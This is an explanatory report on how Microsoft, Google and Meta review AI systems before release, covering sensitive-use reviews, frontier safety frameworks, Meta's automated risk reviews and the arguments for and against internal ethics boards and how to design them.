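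Hao concluded that Facebook had steered the team towards work on bias because this helped the company avoid regulation without threatening growth. A spokesperson disputed this: "We built the Responsible AI team because it was the right thing to do". The company also said that it spread work on misinformation among the teams with the relevant expertise. The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* (2021) reported that LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had used Twitter to accuse the article of journalistic unfairness. Six months later, Facebook's *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) answered similar charges. The company argued that some of its researchers' ideas were not worth the harm they would do to other goals, and that rejecting them did not mean ignoring the problem.

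Facebook has a point, since a rejected proposal doesn't prove that a company put profit first. Hao's evidence about what executives wanted is also weaker than her evidence about how engineers chose models. Her account suggests, too, that applied teams don't hold all the power. According to a former researcher, policy staff under Joel Kaplan, a vice president, blocked a model that detected medical misinformation because it affected conservatives more than liberals. The model had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. Here the people who wanted to deploy were trying to prevent harm, and the veto came from outside the product team. Kaplan's spokesman denied that similar cases in the press formed a pattern and declined to comment on the record about retraining misinformation models.

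### When applied teams find faults or slow a launch

Applied teams have real users and their complaints, among other things that research groups often lack. Researchers who test the clinic assistant on tidy messages may never see a patient write about her husband's symptoms from her own account, but an engineer who reads support tickets will. Participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study found much of the academic work on fairness unusable, often because it assumed that companies had demographic data about their users. The participants instead used substitutes such as language, region or postcode. One said that "the real responsible AI innovation is happening in products".

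Practice has also improved since the early interviews. In the older studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, most fairness tests were improvised by individual enthusiasts or followed a public scandal. From 2023 onwards, more practitioners described regular testing and databases of user-reported failures. In some companies, good documentation counted towards employees' performance targets, so the choice of metric can also favour safety. But only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments, so the review is stronger evidence that procedures have spread than that products have improved.

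Product managers can slow a launch because they control the schedule, and some want to. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) quotes one who asked for more "willingness to slow down in the name of privacy and security", even if it meant losing an early lead in the market. However, there is little direct evidence that applied teams have postponed launches on ethical grounds.

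Bargaining is better documented. In one case from Ahlawat and colleagues' study, an ethics team wanted a generative AI product to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused to lose a feature it considered a selling point but accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. The applied scientist who described the deal disliked such compromises but thought product managers should make the final decision because they must also weigh cost and usefulness to users.

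Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. This makes restraint harder to see than failure. There are exceptions, such as OpenAI's decision to hold back its model GPT-6.1 Astra, but when an applied team quietly drops a bad idea, outsiders have nothing to study. The public record probably makes these teams look more reckless than they are, though nobody can say by how much.

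For the most advanced models, someone well above the applied team may make the final decision on release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rules, under which the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to deploy after hearing recommendations from an internal safety group. Someone still has to produce the evidence for those recommendations before a deadline.

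Researchers know much less about systems that stay inside the company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers have become more open about external releases, but their reasoning about internal deployment remains unclear. It adds that some researchers suspect internal deployment largely lacks formal governance. A team that builds a coding agent for its own colleagues may choose the metric, the risk label and the start date without any reviewer knowing.

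## How do Microsoft, Google and Meta review an AI system before release?

At Microsoft and Meta, the team building an AI system starts the review by filling in a form. A team at either company could therefore describe the clinic assistant as a tool for organizing an inbox. Microsoft then sends sensitive cases to specialists, who can attach conditions to a release, while Meta decided in 2025 to have software do most of its product reviews. Google reviews models separately from the products built on them, but publishes little about how a review begins.

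### Microsoft's form and the people who read it

Microsoft's *Responsible AI* describes how the company's IT department reviews a new AI system. The engineering team registers the system on an internal website during the design phase, explains what it is for and names a "champion", a colleague with responsible AI training who will review the entry. Some answers, such as a plan to publish the tool outside the company, trigger extra requirements. Before release, the team files a much longer assessment covering the data the system will use, the harms it could do and the team's remedies. If the system includes generative AI or has a sensitive use, specialists in responsible AI, security and privacy also read the assessment.

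Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI writes the company's rules and runs its Sensitive Uses reviews. A system needs this review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. One example in Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) is a system that prioritises access to healthcare, which should include an assistant that influences which patient a nurse calls first. Teams must notify the office of such uses, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Microsoft also keeps a list of restricted uses and has added those banned by the European Union's AI Act, such as scoring people on their social behaviour.

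Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team includes engineers, lawyers and social scientists, and it can consult a panel of colleagues who know about subjects such as human rights. After its review, the team gives the project a list of requirements, often stricter than the standard ones, and the project can go live once it has met them.

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). In all of 2024, it had received about 1,300 generative AI cases. Nearly 30% of the recent Sensitive Uses cases were custom systems for particular customers, and more than 30% involved agents or other software that acts with some independence.

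To keep up, Microsoft changed how it sorts generative AI cases. Employees now answer a few factual questions, and the system automatically assigns the matching requirements. This should make the sorting more consistent, because a team has less room to argue about a factual question, such as whether its product handles health records, than about whether the product is risky. A wrong answer still leads to the wrong requirements. Microsoft has added quality checks but does not report how often they find mistakes.

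The risk label also affects who tests the system. Microsoft said in its 2025 filing that developers generally do their own red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. If the company has designated the system high risk, the AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, does it instead. A product with too low a label could therefore miss both the specialist reviewers and the independent testers.

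### What changed at Microsoft in 2026

The Responsible AI Standard is Microsoft's internal rulebook for AI. The company wrote the first version in 2019 and revised it in 2022, then added separate guidance as generative AI and agents arrived. In the latest revision, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams reorganised the entire standard.

The new Standard has different rules for models, for the platforms customers build on, and for finished applications. Each has core requirements that always apply and scenario requirements for particular cases, such as agents, so Microsoft can now add a scenario without rewriting the rest. The clinic assistant would have to meet the core requirements for an application. If the company later let patients chat with the assistant over several weeks, and it retained what they had told it, a new Sensitive Interactions Policy would add rules against encouraging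 emotional dependence.

Another new chapter covers AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies, including those its own staff use. The team deploying one must check the developer's documentation, assess how people might misuse the application and record why it is going ahead despite any remaining risk. When staff use Microsoft's own AI products, the rules for developers apply. The Standard therefore covers some internal deployment. These changes establish which rules apply to a system, but not who decides when a product team and a reviewer disagree.

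Microsoft's senior managers oversee the programme through a Responsible AI Council led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The council meets quarterly, and more than 110 sensitive cases arrive between meetings, so it can set priorities and perhaps settle a few disputes, but it can't examine every launch. A committee of Microsoft's board of directors also receives regular reports.

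Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* lists the Aether (AI Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee under research, where its members help to keep the company's thinking up to date. Aether has no stated role in approving releases, and the Office of Responsible AI reviews sensitive uses. A product manager who wanted to launch the clinic assistant would need to satisfy the office, regardless of what Aether's researchers thought.

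### Microsoft's most advanced models

Microsoft has a separate procedure for the most capable models it develops. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff test a model's general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, during initial training, after it, after further training and before deployment. They repeat the tests at least every six months. A model that does well enough gets a deeper assessment of whether it could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks, and whether it could complete expert work on its own.

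The assessors rate each danger as low, medium, high or critical. For biological weapons, for example, a model is rated medium if it gives some help to an expert working on a known threat, and high if it gives meaningful help to someone with an ordinary science degree. Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium. If the rating is high or critical, staff must add safeguards and test again until the rating falls to medium or below. If they can't lower it that far, the company has promised to pause development and deployment.

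The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive the test results and a recommendation, with arguments that the safeguards are adequate and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. They must also judge whether staff tried in good faith to discover everything the model could do. The decision is binding, but the executives making it work for the company that wants to sell the model.

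Microsoft's framework has gaps. In February 2026 the company added loss of human control over a model and large-scale manipulation of people to its list of dangers, but it was still working out how to test for them and had not set a level at which a model would fail. The framework covers another company's model only if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third as much computing as the original training. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board that the two companies shared.

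Microsoft describes no appeal process for a product team that thinks a requirement is excessive, or for a reviewer whose advice a manager has ignored. Employees can report concerns anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. That would help someone who suspects a colleague of hiding a test result, but it is less useful to a reviewer who thinks the test should have run for another month.

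### Smart Impression, from review to release

Microsoft's account of a radiology tool called Smart Impression shows what a Sensitive Uses review can produce. A radiologist's report lists everything the scan shows and ends with an "impression", which summarises what matters for the patient's treatment. Smart Impression drafts that summary from the radiologist's findings. Like the clinic assistant, it could leave out something urgent.

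The tool needed a review because it used generative AI to support medical decisions. With help from the reviewers, the product team identified the main risks, including drafts that did not match the findings. The team then tested every new version with automated checks and practising radiologists. They looked for mistakes such as a draft that mentioned something absent from the report or did not say where in the body a problem was.

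The reviewers also set requirements, so the team kept the feature off until a radiologist asked for a draft, labelled the draft as AI-generated, and prevented it from being filed without the radiologist's approval. Radiologists could discard a draft or report a problem with it, and customers received a document explaining the tool's limits.

Microsoft then gave the tool to a small group, in which more than 100 radiologists used it on 40,000 reports. The team interviewed some of them and visited three sites. By the end of a wider preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. More than a quarter of the drafts needed substantial changes or went unused, which is a good argument for the approval rule.

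The acceptance rate is weaker evidence that the tool was safe, because a tired radiologist may approve a fluent draft that leaves out a small nodule. To measure how often this happens, Microsoft could have asked other radiologists to check a sample of the accepted drafts against the full reports. It may have done so, but it gives no error rate.

It is also hard to tell how much the review changed, because Microsoft does not say what the product team had planned beforehand or whether the launch date moved. A company selling software to radiologists would probably have made them sign off on each report even without a review.

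A more recent case shows more clearly how testing changed a product. While testing MAI-Image-1, an image generator that Microsoft launched in the autumn of 2025, the team noticed that a request for people jumping on a trampoline could produce pictures of children, even when the request didn't mention them. The team made the filters stricter to reduce the risk of worrying images, and accepted that they would also block some harmless ones. This safety work made the product less convenient, but the model's own developers made the change, so the case is evidence of their care more than of a reviewer's power.

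Microsoft's reviews seem more likely to end in a narrower launch than in a refusal. In May 2026, Microsoft released Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's medical records and wearable data, to a limited group of American adults because those were the people it had tested the product with. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, spent about three months in an early-access programme before its general release in June. It asks for approval before it sends anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission. Counting only the products that a reviewer rejected would miss these useful limits.

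### Google's separate reviews of models and products

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models. Applications that use those models go through other reviews, some by central risk experts and others by forums that specialise in a type of product. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes this arrangement but not who sits on the Launch Review forum, who prepares its papers or how a team can challenge a decision.

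Companies have good reason to review a model separately from the products that use it. The same Gemini model can answer a question in a chat window or, inside the Chrome browser, fill a shopping basket and pay for it. A mistake in the chat window may only mislead someone, but one in the browser could spend their money. Google therefore made the Chrome agent ask for confirmation before it buys anything, posts on social media or uses a password, a safeguard that reviewers looking only at the model would have had little reason to request.

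Google bases its model reviews partly on its Frontier Safety Framework. Before releasing Gemini 3 in late 2025, it tested whether the model reached the framework's levels of dangerous capability, gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside firms such as Apollo Research. It also published a report explaining why it considered the model safe to deploy. Outsiders can check that reasoning, which they cannot do for most products, but the report came out with the model, too late for critics to affect the decision to release it.

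Google has had several councils above these reviews, but it is unclear whether all of them still meet. In April 2025 Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council, which checked research and projects against Google's AI Principles. It also had an AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, which recommended safety measures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Google's February 2026 list of its governance forums includes neither. The company may have closed them, merged them into something else or left them out of a short summary.

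The list does include an AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and the board of directors of its parent company, Alphabet. They discuss the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including technical safety and security, and make recommendations to the board and management. The council is advisory and does not approve launches, but a director who hears something alarming there can raise it at a board meeting.

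The decision that matters to a team with a finished model comes from the Launch Review forum, which is part of the organisation that built the model. The forum's members probably understand the technology better than an outside committee would, but they may also have colleagues who have worked on the model for a year and are waiting for its release.

### Meta's automated reviews

The first version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised not to release a model it rated high risk, and to stop developing one it rated critical, unless it could reduce the danger. A group of company leaders would decide after seeing the test results.

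Most of Meta's launches are more ordinary, such as a new Instagram feature or a change to how WhatsApp handles shared posts. For years, staff reviewed these changes for threats to privacy, harm to children and the spread of false or violent material. Meta's 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the privacy reviews. A product team could not release an update to billions of users until the risk assessors had approved it.

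Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, reported for NPR that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these reviews. According to internal documents they had seen, the product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team confirms that it has met these requirements, then launches. People still review some projects, such as those that raise new risks, but no longer by default, and the product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

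This gives the product team something close to an appeal, since it can ask to consult a person if it wants more advice. The documents Allyn and Bond describe mention no equivalent way for a risk reviewer to call in a worrying project for review.

Meta responded that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". The documents also showed that the company was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both accounts could be true, because a change in a sensitive area can be low-risk. Moving a button on a teenager's settings page, for example, is probably harmless. But it might also make the setting that blocks messages from strangers harder to find, and the questionnaire may not cover that.

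Zvika Krieger, who directed Meta's Responsible Innovation group until 2022, thought some automation would help but warned against taking it too far. He said most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts, and the company did not judge them mainly on privacy. Some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable. She said people could do only so much in a given time and automation could cut duplicated work, but the systems would need human checks.

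Harbath has a point, because reviewers who spend time approving new button colours have less time for a feature that lets strangers contact children. Whether Meta has struck the right balance depends heavily on the audits, and a small audit can miss a serious problem. Suppose the software approves 10,000 changes and 50 of them are dangerous. Auditors who check 100 changes at random have about a 61% chance of finding none of the dangerous ones. They would need to check about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Meta did not tell NPR how many decisions it audits or what the auditors have found.

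Users in the European Union may notice less difference. According to an internal announcement, Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and data in the EU, where the law requires stricter policing of online platforms. The same feature could therefore get a more thorough review for EU users than for users in the United States.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, citing Business Insider, put the number at more than 100, but Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, called it unspecified. Michel Protti, who oversaw privacy and compliance for Meta's products, told staff that the company was moving away from "bespoke, manual reviews" and needed fewer people. The cuts included programme managers for product risk, according to GRC Report's *Meta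 Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*.

The cuts are good evidence that Meta carried out at least part of its plan, but they don't show whether the automated reviews are worse than the old ones. They also make the change harder to reverse, because experienced reviewers have left. Meta's Oversight Board can't replace them because it rules only on posts.

### What the companies count

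The table compares the main reviews. The entry for Meta's product reviews describes the procedure that NPR reported in 2025.

| Review | Trigger | Who decides | Binding? | Figures published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Sensitive Uses | Possible serious effect on life opportunities, safety or human rights | The Sensitive Uses team sets requirements | Yes, though Microsoft does not explain who settles a dispute | More than 450 cases from July 2025 to June 2026 |
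| Microsoft: generative AI | Release of a generative AI product or feature | Responsible AI specialists advise and set requirements | Partly | Nearly 2,500 cases in the same period |
| Microsoft: frontier models | Advanced model, or heavy retraining of one | Executive officers or their delegates | Yes | No count of decisions |
| Google: models | Release of a model | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Yes | No count of decisions |
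| Google: applications | Release of an application | Central risk experts and product forums | Not stated | No count of decisions |
| Meta: product risk | New feature or update | Software in up to 90% of cases, people in the rest | Yes, but the product team confirms that it has complied | None from Meta; the 90% comes from internal documents |

In their accounts, Microsoft, Google and Meta do not say how many launches their reviews refused or delayed. Microsoft reports how many cases it received, but not how many it rejected, postponed or approved only with extra conditions, or how many the product teams withdrew. Google reports that one of its red teams completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, but that figure counts tests rather than release decisions. In its reply to NPR, Meta did not say how many launches its reviewers had stopped under the old system or the software had stopped under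 the new one.

A count of refusals would be hard to interpret on its own. If Microsoft had refused none of its 450 sensitive cases, the reviewers might be weak, or product teams might be fixing problems early because they knew a review was coming. The number of delays and added conditions would help distinguish these explanations. Smart Impression, Copilot Health and Copilot Cowork were all released, but Microsoft chose these examples for its own report and had little reason to include one that wasn't.

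Microsoft could probably produce some of these numbers easily. It logs every project on an internal website, and in 2024 it added a dashboard that tracks whether teams have completed their requirements. Microsoft also argues that the process saves teams from delaying releases and withdrawing products after launch. The obvious way to show this would be to count delays before and after the company introduced the process.

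## What are the arguments for and against an internal board?

Companies publish little about the launches their reviewers stop, so people who disagree about ethics and safety boards mostly argue from incentives. But many of these arguments depend on facts a company could check itself.

### Reasons to have a board

The simplest argument for an internal board is that product managers gain financially from launches, which gives them a reason to judge their products safe, so they should not be the only judges. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product jobs. One manager said promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff".

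This is a good reason to have a second judge, but that judge could be a lawyer or a safety engineer. A board also adds little if the executives who control it want the launch just as much. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Reviewers have skewed incentives too, because people will blame them for approving a harmful product but hardly anyone will notice if they hold back a useful one.

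A second argument for an internal board is that most of the evidence of a fault is inside the company before a launch. Regulators usually learn of the fault afterwards, and part-time directors have little time to read test results, so someone inside must examine them while the product can still be changed. Nigel Duffy, a former AI executive at the accounting firm EY, said in TechTarget's *New AI ethics advisory board will deal with challenges* that many companies might want to keep sensitive discussions in-house, such as whether a system is biased against an ethnic group. They might therefore tell an internal board things they would hide from an outside one.

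But members of an internal board may still see only the report that the applied team wrote for them. The argument for an internal board is much stronger if its members can open the test logs themselves. Secrecy encourages people to be frank with the board, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out whether the board acted on what it heard.

A board can also act before there is a law. A company can release a product in months, while legislation often takes years. Momin Malik, a data scientist at the Mayo Clinic, belongs to an ethics board at Northeastern University that advises other organisations. He told TechTarget that the board was filling a gap left by governments that had been too slow or had failed.

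Existing law covers a good deal, though. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) recalled a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Before a company sets up a board to make up for missing laws, it should check that it is obeying existing ones.

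Staff also need somewhere to take an objection. An engineer who finds a fault often reports to a manager who wants to launch, and complaining can damage the engineer's career. Ali and colleagues found that this personal risk especially harmed workers from marginalised backgrounds. Having a body whose job is to hear objections makes raising one more ordinary. A product manager told Smith and colleagues that clear expectations from leaders free everyone else "to say the thing they're worried about".

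However, a board can't protect employees who complain if their managers can still punish them. Ben Green, editor of *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), observed that engineers who protest against a project often resign or are replaced while the company carries on. A company could check whether its board helps by counting the objections from junior staff and comparing the objectors' later promotions with their colleagues'.

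The last argument for a board is that a standing body keeps precedents. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) lists frequent reorganisation, which can cause a loss of knowledge, as one of three key barriers to responsible AI work. Suppose a board tells the clinic assistant's developers to test messages with urgent symptoms separately, and two years later another team builds a similar assistant for pharmacies. If the board recorded its decision and its reasons, the second team can start with a test that the first took months to discover.

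Shared software can do some of this. One product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that a central measurement tool gave the company "a single functional source of truth". The tool could repeat the test on every new assistant, but it would not show why the board had accepted one missed symptom in 1,000 when a nurse was also reading the messages. A board may not outlast the teams it advises. Another participant said that leaders could undo an ethics team's work overnight.

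### The ethics-washing critique

Wagner argued that much of the debate about ethics offers an easy alternative to government regulation. Nobody can enforce a company's voluntary commitments, but politicians who want to look active may accept them in place of a law. The company then appears responsible without facing new legal limits.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019) put the charge more sharply, defining ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He was describing the European Commission's expert group on AI, of which he was a member, not a company board. Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies and only four were philosophers. He complained that its guidelines no longer contained "red lines", uses of AI that the group would rule out completely. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics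 washing" made in Europe*, he wrote that in the talk of trustworthy AI, ethics debates served as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy.

Metzinger still thought the guidelines were better than anything in the United States or China. The European Union passed its AI Act five years later, so the ethics debate did not prevent a law, although it may have delayed it.

Because his definition depends on a company's purpose, a board could improve several products and still count as ethics washing if the company had created it to prevent legislation. Such motives are hard to prove. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) makes the more testable claim that companies typically hire AI ethicists to approve the latest project but refuse to make any change that would slow development or hurt profits. Ali and colleagues' interviewees did win product changes, which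 counts against this claim, but most of them were not board members.

Wagner set six minimum requirements for a serious ethics initiative, including early involvement of the people it affects, independent outside oversight, openness about the reasons for its decisions, and a clear statement of what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. A board that met them would answer much of his criticism, so his objection is mainly to badly designed boards. But a wholly internal board would need outside help to meet them all, because it can't provide outside oversight of itself.

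The legal scholar Elettra Bietti raised a deeper objection in *Technology Ethics in Action*. She argued that ethical work will mainly serve the company as long as the company commissions, funds and limits it. The work also loses much of its moral value if board members can't question the business itself. They might ask engineers to correct a facial recognition system that makes more mistakes with black people's faces, but they would have little room to ask whether the police should use it.

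Bietti pointed out that IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020 because of political pressure after George Floyd's death, not because of its internal ethics process. One case can't show that internal reviewers never achieve such a change, and she accepted that there were exceptions. She also criticised "ethics bashing", the habit of dismissing moral reasoning because companies misuse the word "ethics".

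Management appoints, funds and informs most internal boards, so this objection applies to all of them to some degree. It is weaker when the chief executive must persuade the directors before closing a board than when the chief executive can close it alone. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes auditors who report directly to the board of directors, so that directors don't have to rely only on the managers being audited for information.

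Payment raises a similar worry. IMD, a Swiss business school, asks whether paid outside advisers will be willing to "bite the hand that feeds them". Judges rule against the governments that pay them, but a government usually can't dismiss a judge for it. Outsiders can check much of a board's independence if the company publishes who appoints its members, who sets its budget and who can remove them, but it is harder to discover what managers left out of the papers they sent the board.

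Bietti's third argument is that even useful ethical work can create a "legitimacy buffer", which makes the public more willing to accept a practice it used to oppose. Legislators may respond the same way, since they have less reason to pass a law if they believe a company is policing itself well. This objection applies to every board, and perhaps most of all to a good one, because a good board is more convincing. Green quotes Metcalf and colleagues, who found that people at Silicon Valley ethics events routinely described ethics as self-regulation needed to "stave off" government rules.

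But companies that regulate themselves do not always oppose legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares two proposals published eight days apart. Anthropic proposed a testing regime, modelled on American aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment. OpenAI proposed an evaluator that could not block deployments. Each company's lobbying once legislators start drafting a bill would be better evidence of its position, because publishing a proposal is easy.

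A board can also strengthen the case for a law. Its members may find problems that the company can't solve alone, and legislators can copy rules that have worked. Bietti herself noted that Axon's ethics board had recognised that public oversight of facial recognition was important.

### What a good board may still cost

An applied team may look less hard for faults once an internal board exists, because its members may assume the board will find them. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that so many teams were involved before a launch that "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Interviewees who thought this way usually worked at larger, more specialised organisations.

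The best reply comes from the same researchers' survey. People whose companies had a policy on generative AI were more likely to report all eight of the responsible practices in the survey, from protecting private data to adversarial testing, or red teaming. For adversarial testing, the odds were about 14 times higher. For example, if 5% of people without a policy ran such tests, about 43% of those with a policy would, which is roughly nine times the share, not 14.

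These results make it less likely that central rules generally make people careless. But respondents described their own behaviour, Google funded the research, and the survey asked about policies and leadership rather than boards. The worry that staff will become careless applies to any board they trust. A company could test it by comparing how many faults product teams find themselves before and after a board begins work.

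A board can also delay harmless products. Alan Pelz-Sharpe, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that software which reads a number off a form needs no audit, unlike a system that makes decisions about someone's health, finances or freedom. Suppose a company launches 1,000 products a year and ten are harmful. If a board reviews them all, stops eight of the harmful ones and wrongly delays 5% of the others, it will hold up about 50 harmless products, or about six for every harmful one it stops. These delays can hurt people, since nurses must keep searching forty messages for the urgent one while a board considers a safe version of the clinic assistant.

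This objection applies mostly to a badly designed board, since the company could send the board only the riskier products. If it reviewed 100 products, including nine of the ten harmful ones, the same board would stop about seven harmful products and delay only about five harmless ones. These results depend on someone sorting the products accurately, often from descriptions that the applied teams supply. Whether the remaining delays are worthwhile depends on how long they last and how serious the harms are, and a company can record both.

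Competition is another problem, because if one company refuses to sell a harmful product, a rival may sell it instead. The refusal then costs the first company money without preventing the harm. The economists Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) discuss this as the "replacement effect" and note that arms sellers and banks use it as an excuse. This pressure exists however well a company designs its board. The Future of Life Institute has urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". Such backsliding would be expected under competitive pressure, although competition may not be the cause.

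The argument that rivals will cause the harm anyway works only if they replace nearly all of it. If a company withholds a product from a million people and rivals sell an equally harmful one to 700,000 of them, the refusal still protects 300,000. Caution can also attract customers. The economic model in *Incentives and ethics* suggests that more ethical firms are likely to have a smaller market share when something constrains prices, but a larger one when the market sets them. AI companies mostly set their own prices, so a careful company need not lose its customers. However, this doesn't help a company that cancels a release, because it has no product to sell.

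The objection is therefore strongest when a board refuses to release a whole product, especially an advanced model that rivals are about to match. It is weak when a board asks for another month of testing on a clinic assistant, since clinics may well prefer the safer product. When a company withholds a product, researchers could follow its would-be customers to see how many buy a substitute and whether that substitute is just as harmful.

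### A central board or specialists in product teams

Instead of funding a board, a company could spend the money on specialists who work inside product teams. Many faults enter a product early, and only its engineers can fix them, so someone who works alongside the engineers may prevent more harm than a committee that meets shortly before launch. A specialist on the clinic assistant might notice in the first week that all the test messages were short, while a board might not hear of this until the engineers had built the product around short messages.

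Ahlawat and colleagues give this view some support. Ethics staff who knew more about product teams' plans could direct their effort to the riskiest work. But working closely with a team did not guarantee influence. One applied scientist's group had tried joining several product teams for detailed projects, each time at a different stage, with different resources and different views of what was going on. Many participants also saw their main job as giving product teams good analysis, and did not think they had the background to make the final decision.

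Formal release procedures gave ethics staff more influence in negotiations. At some companies these procedures began as an optional service, and staff went "banging on virtual doors" to find teams that would take part. The procedures became compulsory once leaders supported them. Central staff can also keep decisions consistent. Specialists in two product teams may disagree about what counts as harmful content, but a shared filter applies the same standard to both products.

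IMD suggests training the whole workforce to make ethical choices instead of "outsourcing ethical responsibility" to a board. On this view, a board's most important job might be to prepare the company to manage without it. The survey by Smith and colleagues suggests a limit to this approach. About 47% of respondents said they had considered and protected data privacy, which people can often do alone, but only 14% had carried out adversarial testing, which usually needs a team, a budget and a manager's approval.

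A company can have both specialists who find problems and a board that decides the cases they can't settle. If it can afford only one, the choice depends on why faults reach the public. Specialists are the better choice if nobody noticed the faults before launch. If somebody noticed but lost the argument, the company needs a board that can overrule the product manager. The company could find out which happened by reviewing its past failures and recording who knew what, and when.

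## How should an internal board be designed?

A board can stop a dangerous launch only if the case reaches it, its members recognise the danger and someone acts on their objection. Much of this depends on rules the company writes before the board first meets. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier group these rules under five choices: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. They wrote for companies that build the most advanced AI, and they were mainly concerned with harm to large groups of people. They make few firm recommendations because they think the best design depends on the company. They also had little research to draw on, so they reasoned from a handful of existing boards and from what is known about corporate governance.

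### What the board is for

A board could advise the directors, oversee releases, help with risk assessments, review how the company manages risk in general, interpret its ethics principles or take reports from whistleblowers. Overseeing releases has the most direct effect on what reaches the public. The board can examine launches one at a time or write a release strategy for all of them, which might require teams to release a smaller model first and wait to see whether people misuse it. A general strategy takes less of the board's time, but only someone looking at the clinic assistant itself would notice that its summaries leave out chest pain.

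A board that advises the directors can influence decisions long before a launch, such as whether to work with the military or accept investors who care mostly about profit. Schuett and colleagues think this works only if the directors take risk seriously and have the means to act on the advice. Schuett and colleagues would like the board to report directly to a risk committee of directors.

They call the whistleblower role very promising but warn that it could easily make things worse. An engineer who reports a hidden fault to a board that then tells her manager is worse off than if she had kept quiet. Staff need to know about the reporting process and trust it, and at least one board member needs experience of handling whistleblower reports.

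A board that takes on several of these jobs may end up judging its own work. If its members help to write the risk assessment for the clinic assistant, they will find it harder to reject that assessment later. *AI Behind Closed Doors* avoids this problem by proposing two bodies for systems that a company uses internally. A team of employees tests the system, sets up the restrictions and writes a report. A separate board reads the report, decides whether staff may use the system, and sets rules for who may use it and for what purposes. The proposal concerns very advanced systems, but the same division would suit ordinary product launches.

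University research ethics boards, an older model, review studies on human subjects before they begin. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) suggests that AI companies borrow this early review, along with continued oversight and a list of veto triggers written in advance. It also points out that research ethics boards protect only study participants. They have no authority over harm to anyone else or over later uses of the findings. A company that copied this limit would protect patients at the two clinics testing the assistant, but not patients at clinics that bought it later.

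### Inside or outside the company

An internal board has better access to information but depends on managers who can shut it down. An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract. Meta's Oversight Board is the most elaborate example: Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a company, and the company contracts with the board's members. An external board could serve several AI companies at once, but its members would need longer to learn how each company works. Schuett and colleagues also expect few companies to accept an external board with real power, because it would reduce their own.

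They think it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. But a company can still give the board power by writing into its release procedure that nobody may switch on a product without the board's approval, and some of the internal review boards described earlier did have decision power. Such a board has no protection against executives who change the procedure. An external board has only partial protection, because a company that breaks its contract with the board may have to pay a penalty, but the board can't force it to withdraw the product.

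A company can get some of the advantages of both. It could appoint outsiders alongside employees and give only the directors the power to close the board. Individual members could also attend meetings of important projects, so they hear about a problem before it appears in a formal report. But members who attend too often may start to feel that the project is theirs.

### Who sits on it

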